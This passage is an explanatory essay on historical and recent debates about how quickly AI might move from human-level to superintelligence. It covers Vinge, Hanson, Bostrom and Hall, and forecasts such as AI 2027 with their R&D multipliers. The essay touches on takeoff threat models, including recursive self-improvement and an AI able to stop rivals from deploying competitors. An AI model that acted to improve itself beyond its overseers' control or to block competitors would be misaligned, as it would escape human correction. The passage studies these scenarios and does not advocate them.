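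A few months earlier, Hanson had applied similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). Production needs many inputs, including land, energy, skilled labour and regulatory approval, and an input that improves more slowly than the others limits the growth of the whole. Even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would gain little at first, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery. Hanson thought that physical processes that do not speed up would limit growth in the same way. Many people supposed that the economy would soon have to double about every two years, as computing power had for half a century, and he thought they were forgetting these processes.

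### Harder tasks and single gains

In his comment on Vinge, Hanson argued that improving a mind gets harder over time, because a sensible engineer starts with the easiest improvements. He thought some people pictured an engineer trying to make itself 1% smarter. If that task never got harder, the engineer's intelligence would become infinite in a finite time, as speed does in Yudkowsky's series of doublings.

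Hanson gave several examples. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so each further year of schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers get better with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do, had not sped up. The IQ example fits badly with More's argument, since it suggests that people have raised their own intelligence, at least as tests measure it, though on Hanson's account this did not set off an explosion.

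In the open discussion Hanson turned this into a small model. An AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10% better, and it tries the most promising ones first. Suppose that each success also makes the AI 10% quicker at finding the next. Successes then come faster and faster if each takes 5% more work than the one before, but more and more slowly if each takes 20% more. In the slower case, the eleventh success takes about 2.4 times as long as the first. Hanson did not estimate how quickly the ideas get harder, so either outcome is possible under the model.

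Yudkowsky replied that the important steps would be changes to the AI's basic architecture, and that optimisation would matter less. Hanson answered that programmers also have a list of ideas for new architectures and try the best ones first. This matters for the two stages because faster hardware is enough to make a mind quicker, but a better mind would most likely come from a new architecture. If architectural ideas run out faster than programming tricks do, AI could become very fast while staying at human quality.

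The two also disagreed about what AI progress consists of. Yudkowsky saw a few great breakthroughs and many failures. Hanson replied that, if so, the breakthroughs would fit on one page, and whoever understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this is far from true, he concluded that progress depends on many small insights that take years to collect. Douglas Lenat had drawn the same lesson from EURISKO and gone on to build Cyc, a huge database of everyday knowledge. Hanson still held his view years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

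The one-page test is less decisive than it seems. Darwin's theory of natural selection also fits on a page, but reading that page is not enough to become a biologist. A field can require years of practice even if its largest advances came from a few ideas. Even if progress does consist of small insights, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster might find them a thousand times faster, except where it has to wait for experiments.

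Hanson's other objection was that a gain in speed raises output only once. A mind that finishes its calculations sooner, because it is smarter or has a faster clock, makes some kinds of production cheaper. Output jumps, then grows at the old rate. Hanson put the growth of world consumption in 1995 at 3.4% a year, counting population growth. If faster thinking doubled consumption once, the world would gain about 21 years' worth of growth at once. After 50 years, consumption would be about 11 times its original level, compared with about 27 times if faster thinking had instead doubled the growth rate to 6.8%.

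Hanson cited two facts as evidence. Growth sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains ran no faster. Over the last century, computing became vastly faster while the growth rate barely changed. The first fact shows that growth can speed up for other reasons, which doesn't count against faster thinking as another cause. The second is more relevant, but the computers of that century were tools for people who still thought at human speed. Amdahl's formula predicts a small effect in that case, and a larger one once machines do most of the thinking.

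The objection about single gains also depends on the one about harder tasks. If research never gets harder, scientists who think ten times faster keep making discoveries ten times as fast, which can permanently raise the growth rate. The effect is a single jump only if discoveries get harder to make as they accumulate. And if hardware keeps improving, an AI can get faster every year, with each gain adding another jump.

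Hanson did expect growth to speed up eventually. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), he announced a paper that "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century. He had written the first version of that paper on 11 September 1998, in the middle of the debate. He later explained the idea to a wider public in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. Growth became about 250 times as fast when hunting gave way to farming, and about 60 times as fast again when farming gave way to industry. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson wrote that after a third change of that size it would double every week to every month, but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months.

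Hanson thinks the most likely cause is machines that do most mental work merely as well as people do. Manufacturers could produce such workers much faster than parents and schools can, and each worker would get cheaper as computing did. His forecast does not require the machines to become more intelligent after that. It is compatible with the 1998 objection because the faster growth would come mainly from manufacturing workers rather than from how fast each one thinks. If Hanson is right, AI could transform the world economy during the weakly superhuman stage, or even before it, while a better mind might still be a long way off.

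### Vinge's replies

Vinge did not really answer either critic on how hard it would be to make a better mind. Most people he had talked to found human-level AI harder to believe in than the step beyond it, while More had greater doubts about the step beyond. Vinge therefore spent most of his reply to More on the doubt about human-level AI. He imagined an analyst in 2050 who has to explain why it never came.

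The analyst's explanation is "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the most a software system can achieve grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each thousandfold increase in hardware power would add the same amount, so a millionfold increase would bring only twice the gain of a thousandfold one. Vinge stressed that he was not proposing the law as a true principle. He used it to explain a future without human-level AI, but it would support More's view equally well, because better hardware would improve even a human-level AI only in small, equal steps.

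Vinge suggested a test of the Counterpoint. He would bet on it if programming remained deterministic engineering. He thought the Singularity was more likely if developers of very large systems turned to unpredictable, biological methods. In that case, animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems in ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which developers train instead of writing line by line, later took over the field, so Vinge's test came out against the Counterpoint.

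On the speed of the transition, Vinge referred More to his own earlier reply to Bostrom, which made the comparison with natural selection and faster simulation. Hanson complained that this only rephrased a paragraph of the 1993 essay. The complaint is fair, because the comparison gives a reason to expect some acceleration but no way to work out whether the change would take a week or thirty years.

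Vinge's reply to Hanson dealt with whether people could understand superhuman minds and did not address the growth objection. But Vinge had come to think it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no greater than a human intellect. Such a creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, because the rest of its mind would unconsciously sift vast amounts of information. It could be strongly superhuman in what it achieves even if the part that makes its decisions is only of human quality. Developers might then get from weakly to strongly superhuman AI by improving everything except that part.

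On 16 September Hanson gave up trying to focus the discussion on Vinge's analysis. He wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast change would come but was not willing to elaborate on or defend them.

### Hall's ladder

Hall's version of the view has more definite stages, which he names with Greek prefixes in *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of *Beyond AI*.

| Stage | Ability compared with humans | Role |
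|---|---|---|
| Hypohuman | Below the human range | Most AI at the time of writing |
| Diahuman | Crossing the human range, ahead in some skills and behind in others | Learns what it needs and, later, decides what to learn |
| Epihuman | Just above any individual, equal to about a thousand very bright people | Stands in for a fairly large company or a research field |
| Hyperhuman | Equal to a thousand epihuman AIs, tightly integrated | Outdoes the whole human scientific community |

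Hall suggests picturing an epihuman AI as the ten smartest people one knows, with their egos removed and each copied a hundred times, or as a single very bright person who has a thousand times as long for every task. He treats the two as interchangeable, so his epihuman stage includes both Vinge's weakly superhuman mind and large groups of ordinary minds.

Like Bostrom in 1998, Hall attributes the thousandfold speed-up to improving hardware alone, and he expects it ten years after the first human-level AI. Such an AI could complete a college course in ten minutes, write a well-researched book in two or three hours, and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. These figures are about right for a thousandfold speed-up, but his figure of one second to read an average book is too low, since it implies that a person reads one in 17 minutes.

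Hall thinks such an AI could probably earn $100 million a year or more in the economy of his day, but couldn't take over an established industry, let alone the world. He estimates that about a thousand top people were then working on the core questions of AI, so an epihuman AI could improve itself about as fast as the whole field was already improving AI. It would earn nothing while it did so, so like any business, it would have to decide how much of its income to reinvest. A hyperhuman AI, by contrast, would soon improve itself significantly faster than people could.

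*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) gives further reasons for expecting delay. Hall asks whether there is a level of ability at which a learning machine can improve itself without limit, and tries to separate this question from processing speed. Chimpanzees are clearly below that level, since they would never build a chimp-level AI however long they worked on it. The scientific community seems to be above it, because there is no obvious limit to what science can learn. An average person may be just below it. Hall suggests that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially.

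Hall therefore thinks human-level AI is not enough to start a takeoff. Developers first have to raise it to the level of a research scientist, and then they need a community of such AIs, because a lone mind can get stuck in its own habits of thought. He estimated that running a single human-level AI in 2007 would take one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers, so a community was not feasible. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, since automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. That forecast was wrong. AI became good at programming early, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a slow takeoff.

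Hall does not say how long the epihuman stage would last, but his numbers allow an estimate. If hardware alone drove progress, a human-level AI would become epihuman in ten years, and another thousandfold gain would take ten more. The second gain would take less time if the AI worked on improving itself. Suppose a thousand human researchers can double an AI's ability in a year, and the first epihuman AI joins them full time. The research effort doubles at once, and it keeps growing as the AI improves. The AI needs about ten doublings to match a thousand epihuman AIs.

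| Assumption about the research | Time from epihuman to hyperhuman |
|---|---|
| All of it is thought, and it gets no harder | 1 year |
| A tenth of it cannot be sped up | 1.9 years |
| Half of it cannot be sped up | 5.5 years |
| All of it is thought, but each doubling takes twice as much work as the last | 6.2 years |

Including the first ten years, the stage from human-level to hyperhuman AI lasts between 11 and about 16 years in these examples. That is a soft takeoff in Vinge's terms and a moderate or slow one in Bostrom's. Most of that time passes before the AI contributes much to its own improvement. A developer who could afford a thousand times more hardware at the start could skip most of the first ten years, and the stage would then last between one and about six years.

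In these figures, a hyperhuman AI is a thousand times more of the same thing, but Hall also requires the thousand parts to be tightly integrated. If integration is easy, anyone who owns a thousand epihuman AIs can connect them into a hyperhuman one almost at once. If it is hard, building a hyperhuman AI depends on the better ideas about intelligence that More believed were missing, and we can't use a hardware schedule to predict when someone will find them.

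## The view that the two stages differ only in degree

More, Hanson and Hall disagreed with Vinge about how long it would take to get from a fast mind to a better one. Some participants in the same discussions doubted that there is a definite step between the two. If a better mind is only a mind with more speed and memory, the weakly superhuman stage has no clear end, so there is no exact answer to how long it would last.

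### Simulating a better mind by hand

On 14 September 1998, during the debate about Vinge, Doug Bailey, a member of the Extropians list, asked whether a superintelligence could achieve anything that billions of humans with enough time and resources could not. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, answered that in principle it could not. A strong superintelligence would surely be computable, meaning that some program would reproduce everything it does, and people could carry out that program by hand, as he had argued in 1997. He now used this point to question the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence.

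He then took back much of the conclusion, writing that in practice superintelligences might have so much more processing power that it would be "least misleading" to call them qualitatively superior. The extra power would also help them quickly find better rules of thumb and concepts, so a large enough difference in degree would look like a difference in kind.

The practical gap is large. At Bostrom's lower estimate of the brain's computing power, 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a person performing one operation per second would need about 3.2 million years to simulate one second of human-level thought. Eight billion people dividing the work perfectly would need three and a half hours. For a mind with a thousand times the computing power of Bostrom's higher estimate, they would need about 400 years per second of thought. In practice, they could not divide the work perfectly, because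 many steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

The people running the simulation would also need the superintelligence's program before they could start. Finding that program is the hard part, and according to More it might take centuries. They could test every possible program in turn, but that would take far longer than the simulation. So the argument shows that human-quality minds could run a better mind, but it gives very little indication of how soon they could design one.

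Bailey had also suggested that a philosopher in Roman times, given Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and the chance to test some members of the list, would conclude that they were superintelligent. Bostrom replied with a distinction from psychology between fluid intelligence, which is closer to raw processing power, and crystallised intelligence, which depends on knowledge and conceptual tools. He argued that a gifted Roman child who grew up today could do whatever people today can do, but that no amount of education would make a person of today the equal of a superintelligence.

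This test is better than simulation by hand because it allows a human lifetime rather than millions of years. It also counts against the view that the two stages differ only in degree. If no education can close a gap within a lifetime, the gap is one of kind for most practical purposes, even if unlimited time would close it. But Bostrom added that the line between the two sorts of intelligence isn't sharp either.

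### Whether people could understand a greater mind

Two months earlier the list had argued about a related question, whether humans could comprehend a superintelligence. Damien Sullivan (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, argued that they could, because people can act as universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program given unlimited memory. No programming language can compute more than such a machine can, and Sullivan thought no mind could either. If a computer could emulate Sullivan, Sullivan could emulate the computer, "unless we run out of memory".

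Sullivan accepted that the understanding might come too late to be useful. He compared the situation to an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day. In his view, the old processor has still broken a code even if the code is out of date by then. In an earlier essay, he had conceded that beings who thought a thousand times faster might overwhelm humanity without being incomprehensible.

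The physicist Michael Nielsen (1998) objected to that essay the same day, in another message titled *Re: The Singularity*. He pointed out that two machines may be able to compute the same functions but need very different amounts of time and memory. His example was the quantum computer. Writing out the full state of 300 quantum bits can take 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. An ordinary computer may therefore be unable to simulate a modest quantum one, even if it used all the matter in the observable universe. Nielsen argued that if a brain is an ordinary computer, it may be qualitatively weaker than the computers physics allows.

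The example shows more about machines than about minds, since people can build quantum computers and use them as tools. But Nielsen's point about resources doesn't depend on quantum physics. For example, a puzzle might have 100 yes-or-no choices and one right combination. Any mind could solve it in principle, but one that tries every combination may have to check about 10<sup>30</sup> of them and would never finish, while one that knows a better method might need only a million steps. Making the first mind a thousand times faster would let it handle only ten more choices in the same time, and making it a million times faster would let it handle only twenty more.

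A reader of Bostrom's later book pointed out that steadily increasing a mind's speed steadily shortens the time it needs for every task, whereas steadily improving its quality can make the time for some tasks drop suddenly. By this test, a better mind differs from a faster one wherever a better method exists, but some problems have none. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently solve Succinct Circuit Value, a problem Nielsen mentioned in his comment on Vinge. A superintelligence would therefore be stuck on large cases of it as well.

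In *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998), Hanson doubted that a superintelligence could be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He argued that AI research, psychology and neuroscience already have concepts for describing a "zoo of possible minds". If the most important minds were beyond human understanding, those sciences would have to be missing the concepts that matter most. Hanson thought that enough people with enough time could understand nearly anything important, although they would often fail to predict the details.

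Hanson developed this view in his comment on Vinge, where he accepted one sharp line, between animals and humans. Animals have impressive skills but can hardly form abstractions or communicate them, while humans have a general language in which they can express almost anything. A goldfish can't understand people because it can't think abstractly at all, and humans are already past that point. This is the best reply to Vinge's example of a dog that couldn't reach human insight however fast its mind ran. The dog is below the only line Hanson recognised, so its failure is no evidence of a second line above humans.

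But people can understand a mind without being able to do what it does. A programmer can understand how a chess program chooses its moves and still lose to it every time. Even if Hanson is right that people could grasp the general nature of any mind, a strongly superhuman one could still solve problems they could not. His argument is a stronger objection to Vinge's other claim, that the world after the Singularity is unknowable.

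Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, but he kept the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than past progress. He also told Sullivan that he did not expect superhumans to compute effectively with infinite numbers. By then none of them was defending the idea that a mind could compute more than a Turing machine. They still disagreed about how much a mind could do with the time and memory it had.

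### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Sixteen years later, Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, divided superintelligence into three forms.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but several orders of magnitude faster. The term is a newer name for weak superintelligence. Such minds would want to live close together, because light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like 18 hours to a mind running a million times faster than a person.

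A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing group across many general fields. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with present-day technology and a million times Earth's population. If a scientist like Newton or Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once, without anyone there needing to be cleverer than the cleverest people on Earth.

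A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than a human's, and ants live in large, well-organised societies, so neither computing power nor numbers can account for human abilities, and something about the design of the human brain must matter. He also cites people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes although most of their other abilities are normal. They lack a specialised mental mechanism, and perhaps all humans lack other mechanisms that a different mind could have.

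That evidence supports Vinge's idea of strong superhumanity better than the dog example did, because it includes differences between humans. It still doesn't show how much a mind would gain from any machinery it lacks. Hanson could answer that general language lets people work around such gaps, just as someone with amusia can still study the physics of music.

Bostrom compares the three forms by their direct and indirect reach. Direct reach is what a mind can do as it is, and indirect reach includes what it can do by first building another kind of mind. The forms differ in direct reach. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that must be done in order, and having many minds helps most with work that divides into separate parts. Quality helps with problems whose parts all depend on one another and offer no way to check a partial answer. For example, Bostrom doubts that an office building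 full of hacks could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote alone.

*Superintelligence 5*, a summary of this chapter for an online reading group, suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable crowd, which has to spend time communicating. A crowd's main advantage is its variety of knowledge and approaches, but one fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

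In the discussion below the summary, a commenter doubted that MegaEarth would gain much from its geniuses. By their count, significant advances per scientist fell a thousandfold or more between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists grew. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Either way, a million times as many people would make far less than a million times as many discoveries.

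Bostrom argues that the indirect reaches are equal because each form could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. This is a more realistic version of his 1998 argument, since a fast mind can build a better one and let it run instead of simulating it by hand. But "eventually" is as vague as "given enough time and resources" was. Bostrom notes that present-day humans have the same indirect reach if they can ever build a superintelligence. So two minds can have equal indirect reach even if one is centuries behind the other in what it can do. Bostrom expects any superintelligence to build the other forms sooner than humans could build their first, but that could still take anywhere from a few days to a century.

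The borders between the forms are also unclear. Bostrom writes that if the inhabitants of MegaEarth kept improving how they worked together, they could eventually merge into a single mind and become a quality superintelligence. In an endnote he adds that speed and quality are hard to tell apart in an AI not modelled on the brain. The owner of such a program can often use extra computing power to get the same answer sooner, or to search further and get a better answer in the same time. The two old stages are therefore easier to separate for uploads, which copy a brain's design, than for the kind of AI that developers have built.

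### How "weak" and "strong" changed their meaning

In the next chapter of the book, Bostrom brings back the phrase "strong superintelligence" with a new meaning. It is now a level of intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. It is the last of four milestones:

1. **Human baseline.** The system matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries. Takeoff begins here.
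2. **Crossover.** The system's own work becomes the main cause of its further improvement.
3. **Civilisation baseline.** The system matches the combined intellectual ability of humanity.
4. **Strong superintelligence.** Takeoff is complete.

Crossover fits awkwardly in this list because it depends on who does the work, not on how able the system is. *Superintelligence 6* places it second, but Bostrom writes only that it may come sometime during the takeoff. The summary uses Google to show how far away crossover could be. If Google's staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, making the search engine 10% faster would save them 0.05% of their time. Google would have to improve a large share of what its staff rely on before its own products became the main cause of its progress.

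Bostrom fixes the human and civilisation baselines at their 2014 levels. One member of the reading group noticed that, oddly, an AI could then become a strong superintelligence before crossover, because people and their tools may keep improving and go on contributing more to the AI than it does itself. Another member thought the baselines should rise over time, because with fixed ones a team of people using good enough software might count as strongly superintelligent.

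The meaning of "weak" also changed. In 1998, a weak superintelligence surpassed human thinking only in speed. In 2014, Bostrom writes that biological enhancement, such as selecting embryos for intelligence, would at best lead to "relatively weak forms of superintelligence". The enhanced people would think better than other people, though no faster, and "weak" here means only that they would not be very far ahead.

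The AI Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence*, a wiki page last updated in December 2024, instead defines a weak superintelligence as one developed from humans, through brain emulation, brain implants, genetic engineering or drugs, and a strong one as any that does not share the architecture of the human brain. Under this definition, a superintelligence built like today's language models would be strong from the start, with no weak stage, however small its lead over people.

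The three usages give different answers about the same machines:

| System | Bostrom, 1998 | Bostrom, 2014 | AI Alignment Forum wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| One upload running 1,000 times faster than a brain | Weak | Superintelligent, but not strong | Weak |
| A billion such uploads, loosely cooperating | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| An AI unlike a brain that is faster and better than any person, but no match for all of humanity | Strong | Superintelligent, but not strong | Strong |

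The billion uploads are strong in the 2014 sense because they do as much thinking as a trillion people, well over a hundred times the population of 2014. But none of them has an idea that the original person could not have had.

In a later online discussion, one participant objected that Bostrom defines takeoff as the move from human-level intelligence to superintelligence, but that "superintelligence" in the book can mean either outperforming the best individuals or far surpassing humanity as a whole. The participant also found it unclear whether an AI has to beat the humans of a fixed date or the humans and rival projects that exist when it arrives. Neither threshold seemed very useful to the participant, who preferred to ask whether an AI could match an average engineer in some difficult, messy area of science, and later whether it could stop anyone from deploying a competitor.

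Another participant suggested naming the unit of time instead of calling a takeoff slow or fast, but people would still have to agree on what counts as its end.

### One trajectory with two takeoff times

Suppose developers can easily copy and speed up the first human-level AI, but nobody knows how to design a better one. After two years, the copies together do a hundred times as much thinking as humanity. After twenty years, they produce a mind that is better in kind. Suppose instead that someone finds a better design three days after the first human-level AI appears, but computing power is so scarce that five years pass before such minds vastly outthink humanity.

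| What happens | Time from human level to a mind better in kind | Time from human level to vastly beyond humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and speed come first | 20 years | 2 years |
| A better design comes first | 3 days | 5 years |

The last column shows the takeoff as Bostrom measured it in 2014, and both cases are moderate on his scale. By the older meaning of "strong", the first takeoff is slow and the second is fast. Two forecasters who expect the same events could therefore report takeoff times that differ by a factor of ten in the first case and about 600 in the second.

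The choice of end point also affects what counts as evidence. Bostrom expects a short takeoff partly because a project with human-level AI could quickly buy far more hardware. More hardware would give it more minds or faster ones, so this is a good reason to expect a short time in the last column. It is a much weaker reason to expect a mind that is better in kind to follow soon, because that also depends on how much a large number of fast minds of human quality can discover.

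## Forecasts that keep graded stages above human level

Since 2024, several forecasters have divided the range above human level into stages, and some have estimated when AI will reach each one. They rarely use the words "weak" and "strong", but most of their sequences start with AI that outperforms people by being faster and more numerous, and end with AI that thinks better than people do.

### Aschenbrenner's fast copies and better minds

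Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in 2024. In one of them, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he described what would follow once AI could do the work of an expert AI researcher. He thought AI could easily reach that level by the end of 2027.

The change Aschenbrenner described begins with quantity. He assumed a person thinks at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute, and calculated that the chips available by then could do the thinking of about 100 million human researchers. Companies could also run fewer AI copies at higher speed, and a copy running at 100 times human speed would do a year's work in less than four days. No copy has to be cleverer than the researcher it replaces, so this is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity, but with many copies as well as greater speed.

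Quality would improve because the copies would work on AI algorithms. Aschenbrenner estimated that these were becoming about three times as efficient every year, which compounds to a hundred-thousandfold gain in ten years. He expected the automated researchers to make ten years of progress in one. A gain of about that size had separated OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4, which he compared to a preschooler and a smart high-school student. After another such gain, he wrote, AI would be "qualitatively smarter" than people, perhaps as an adult is smarter than a child in elementary school.

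This comparison is much milder than Vinge's comparison with a dog, because a child has the same kind of brain as an adult and will grow into one. Elsewhere in the essay, Aschenbrenner expected behaviour that people "couldn't even begin to understand", which is closer to Vinge's view. His efficiency figures can't show which is right, because they measure how much less computing power a given result takes, and a company could use much of that gain to run more copies of the AI it already has.

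In Aschenbrenner's forecast, how soon superintelligence arrives depends mostly on how much more automated researchers could learn from each experiment. He accepted that a million times more research effort would not make progress a million times faster, since experiments would still need scarce computing power. But he found it hard to believe that so many excellent researchers couldn't get at least ten times as much out of each experiment. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. If researchers get only three times as much from each experiment, a decade of progress would take more than three years instead of one. He also allowed for a delay of a couple of years if the last tenth of a researcher's job proved hard to automate, which would put superintelligence at the end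 of the 2020s.

### The four milestones of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, divided the same period more finely. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a story in which AI goes from automating code to superintelligence within a single year. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The story's numbers for the range above human level come from a supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), *Takeoff Forecast*, which defines four milestones:

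- **Superhuman coder.** With 5% of its computing power, an AI company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers. Each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** This AI has the same advantages in speed and numbers, but can do the whole job of the best AI researcher, including deciding which experiments to run.
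- **Superintelligent AI researcher.** It is still 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous, and it is also better than the best human researcher. Its lead over that researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median one.
- **Artificial superintelligence.** At every cognitive task, its lead over the best human professional is twice the best professional's lead over the median one.

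Each milestone has an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with people alone. At a multiplier of 25, a company makes a year of ordinary progress in about two weeks. The forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that nobody increases the computing power used for training after that.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Years to the next milestone for people alone | Forecast time to the next milestone | Median date | Date in the story |
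|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 0.3 years | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.16 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

On these figures, AI does in about a year what would take people more than a century. The median date for superintelligence is a few months later than the three median gaps add up to, because each gap could be much longer than its median but only a little shorter. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for that date runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They also gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, which would eliminate the first gap.

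### Where the multipliers come from

The superhuman coder's multiplier is an estimate of the benefit of faster coding when experiments take as long as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster. They then guessed how much a research team would gain from smaller experiments, fewer bugs and moving its chips quickly to whichever project needed them. They multiplied these guesses to get 5.8 and settled on 5.

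The forecasters used three methods to estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up progress. The first starts with a company whose whole staff works 30 times faster on the same chips. Each person then has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of their own time, which the forecasters estimated, partly from informal polls, would cut the 30-fold gain to 22% of its size, or a multiplier of about 7. Having 30 times as many workers triples that, raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5, and the similarity of the copies roughly halves it, for a total of 26. The second method, a survey of AI company staff, gave 24 after some adjustments. The third, which extended the list of guesses used for the superhuman coder, gave 417. The forecasters rejected that figure because it felt too high, which is also a reason to doubt the multiplier of 5 that they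 got for the coder from the same kind of guesses.

The next increase, from 25 to 250, is more relevant to the old distinction between a faster mind and a better one. The superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher have the same speed and numbers, so the increase has to come from better thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland had asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was a little over sixfold, and 3.25-fold when counting only "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Two more 3.25-fold steps multiply progress by 3.25<sup>2</sup>, or about ten.

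Eight friends' opinions are weak evidence about differences between people, and even weaker evidence about AI that outperforms everyone. If better thinking did not raise the multiplier above 25, the two steps from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence would take about four and a half years instead of half a year.

### How the forecast calculates a gap

For the gap between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long it would take people alone. They assumed that each doubling of all the research done so far improves an AI researcher by the same factor. By their estimate, the field would have done ten years' worth of research, measured at the 2025 rate, when AI matched the company's median researcher. People alone would need five more years to bring it level with the best one, so the total would grow from 10 to 15, or by a factor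 of 1.5. The superintelligent researcher is twice that distance further on, so the total has to grow by the same factor twice more:

15 × 1.5<sup>2</sup> − 15 ≈ 19 years

If the multiplier stayed at 25, AI would get through those 19 years in about nine months. But the multiplier rises as the AI improves. If it rises by the same percentage with every human year of work completed, the time is:

time = (H ÷ m<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − m<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>2</sub>) ÷ ln(m<sub>2</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>)

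Here H is the number of human years, and m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the multipliers at the beginning and end. With 19 human years and multipliers of 25 and 250, the formula gives 0.30 years, which matches the median from their simulation. The first half of the work takes about 82 days and the second half 26. By the same formula, the last step, which is 95 human years of work, takes two months.

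The result depends heavily on the initial five-year estimate, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80% range of 1 to 25 years. If the true figure is 1 year, people alone would need 2.3 years to cross the whole gap, and AI would need two weeks. If it is 25 years, people would need almost 400 years and AI about six. This range doesn't include uncertainty about the multipliers, which they said they had not had time to model. Three professional forecasters they consulted put the same gap at one year.

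### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

At the end of 2025 the group replaced both this forecast and its separate forecast for the superhuman coder with a single model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages. AI automates coding, then research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers. The milestones changed as well:

| April 2025 | December 2025 | New definition |
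|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Automated Coder | Can replace a company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superhuman AI researcher | Makes all human AI researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | Leads the company's top researcher by twice that researcher's lead over the median |
| None | Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
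| Artificial superintelligence | Artificial superintelligence | Leads the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first two definitions now depend on whether a company would still need people, rather than on a stated speed. This makes them easier to check, but they no longer distinguish AI that surpasses people in speed from AI that surpasses them in ability. A company might lay off its coders because AI writes better code, or because it writes adequate code at a thousandth of the cost.

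The definition of superintelligence uses the gap between the best and median professionals as its unit. Kokotajlo and Lifland measured such gaps as ratios in April 2025. Lifland later adopted an estimate that a company's best researcher has about four times the research taste of its median one. By that estimate, a superintelligent AI researcher would have 16 times the taste of the best researcher and 64 times that of the median. In an occupation where the best people are only 10% better than the median, an AI could qualify by being 21% better than the best. Chalmers set a much higher bar for AI++, suggesting that it be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

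In the model, the length of takeoff depends mainly on whether AI gets better at choosing experiments faster than useful ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even with no further gains in coding or computing power. Otherwise, progress slows, and AI may need more chips to reach superintelligence. Yudkowsky's 1998 argument depended on much the same question, and he could only guess at the answer.

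In simulations with the model, some takeoffs lasted only a few months and others slowly fizzled out. Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. The remaining 40% is the chance of a takeoff longer than three years, which would be soft by Vinge's 2005 definition.

### The forecasts revised in 2026

The new model initially put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* models had, mostly because its authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In January 2026, the group wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it had been highly uncertain about dates in April 2025 and still was. Its forecast dates moved earlier again over the rest of the year.

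| Date in 2026 | Main reason for the revision | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
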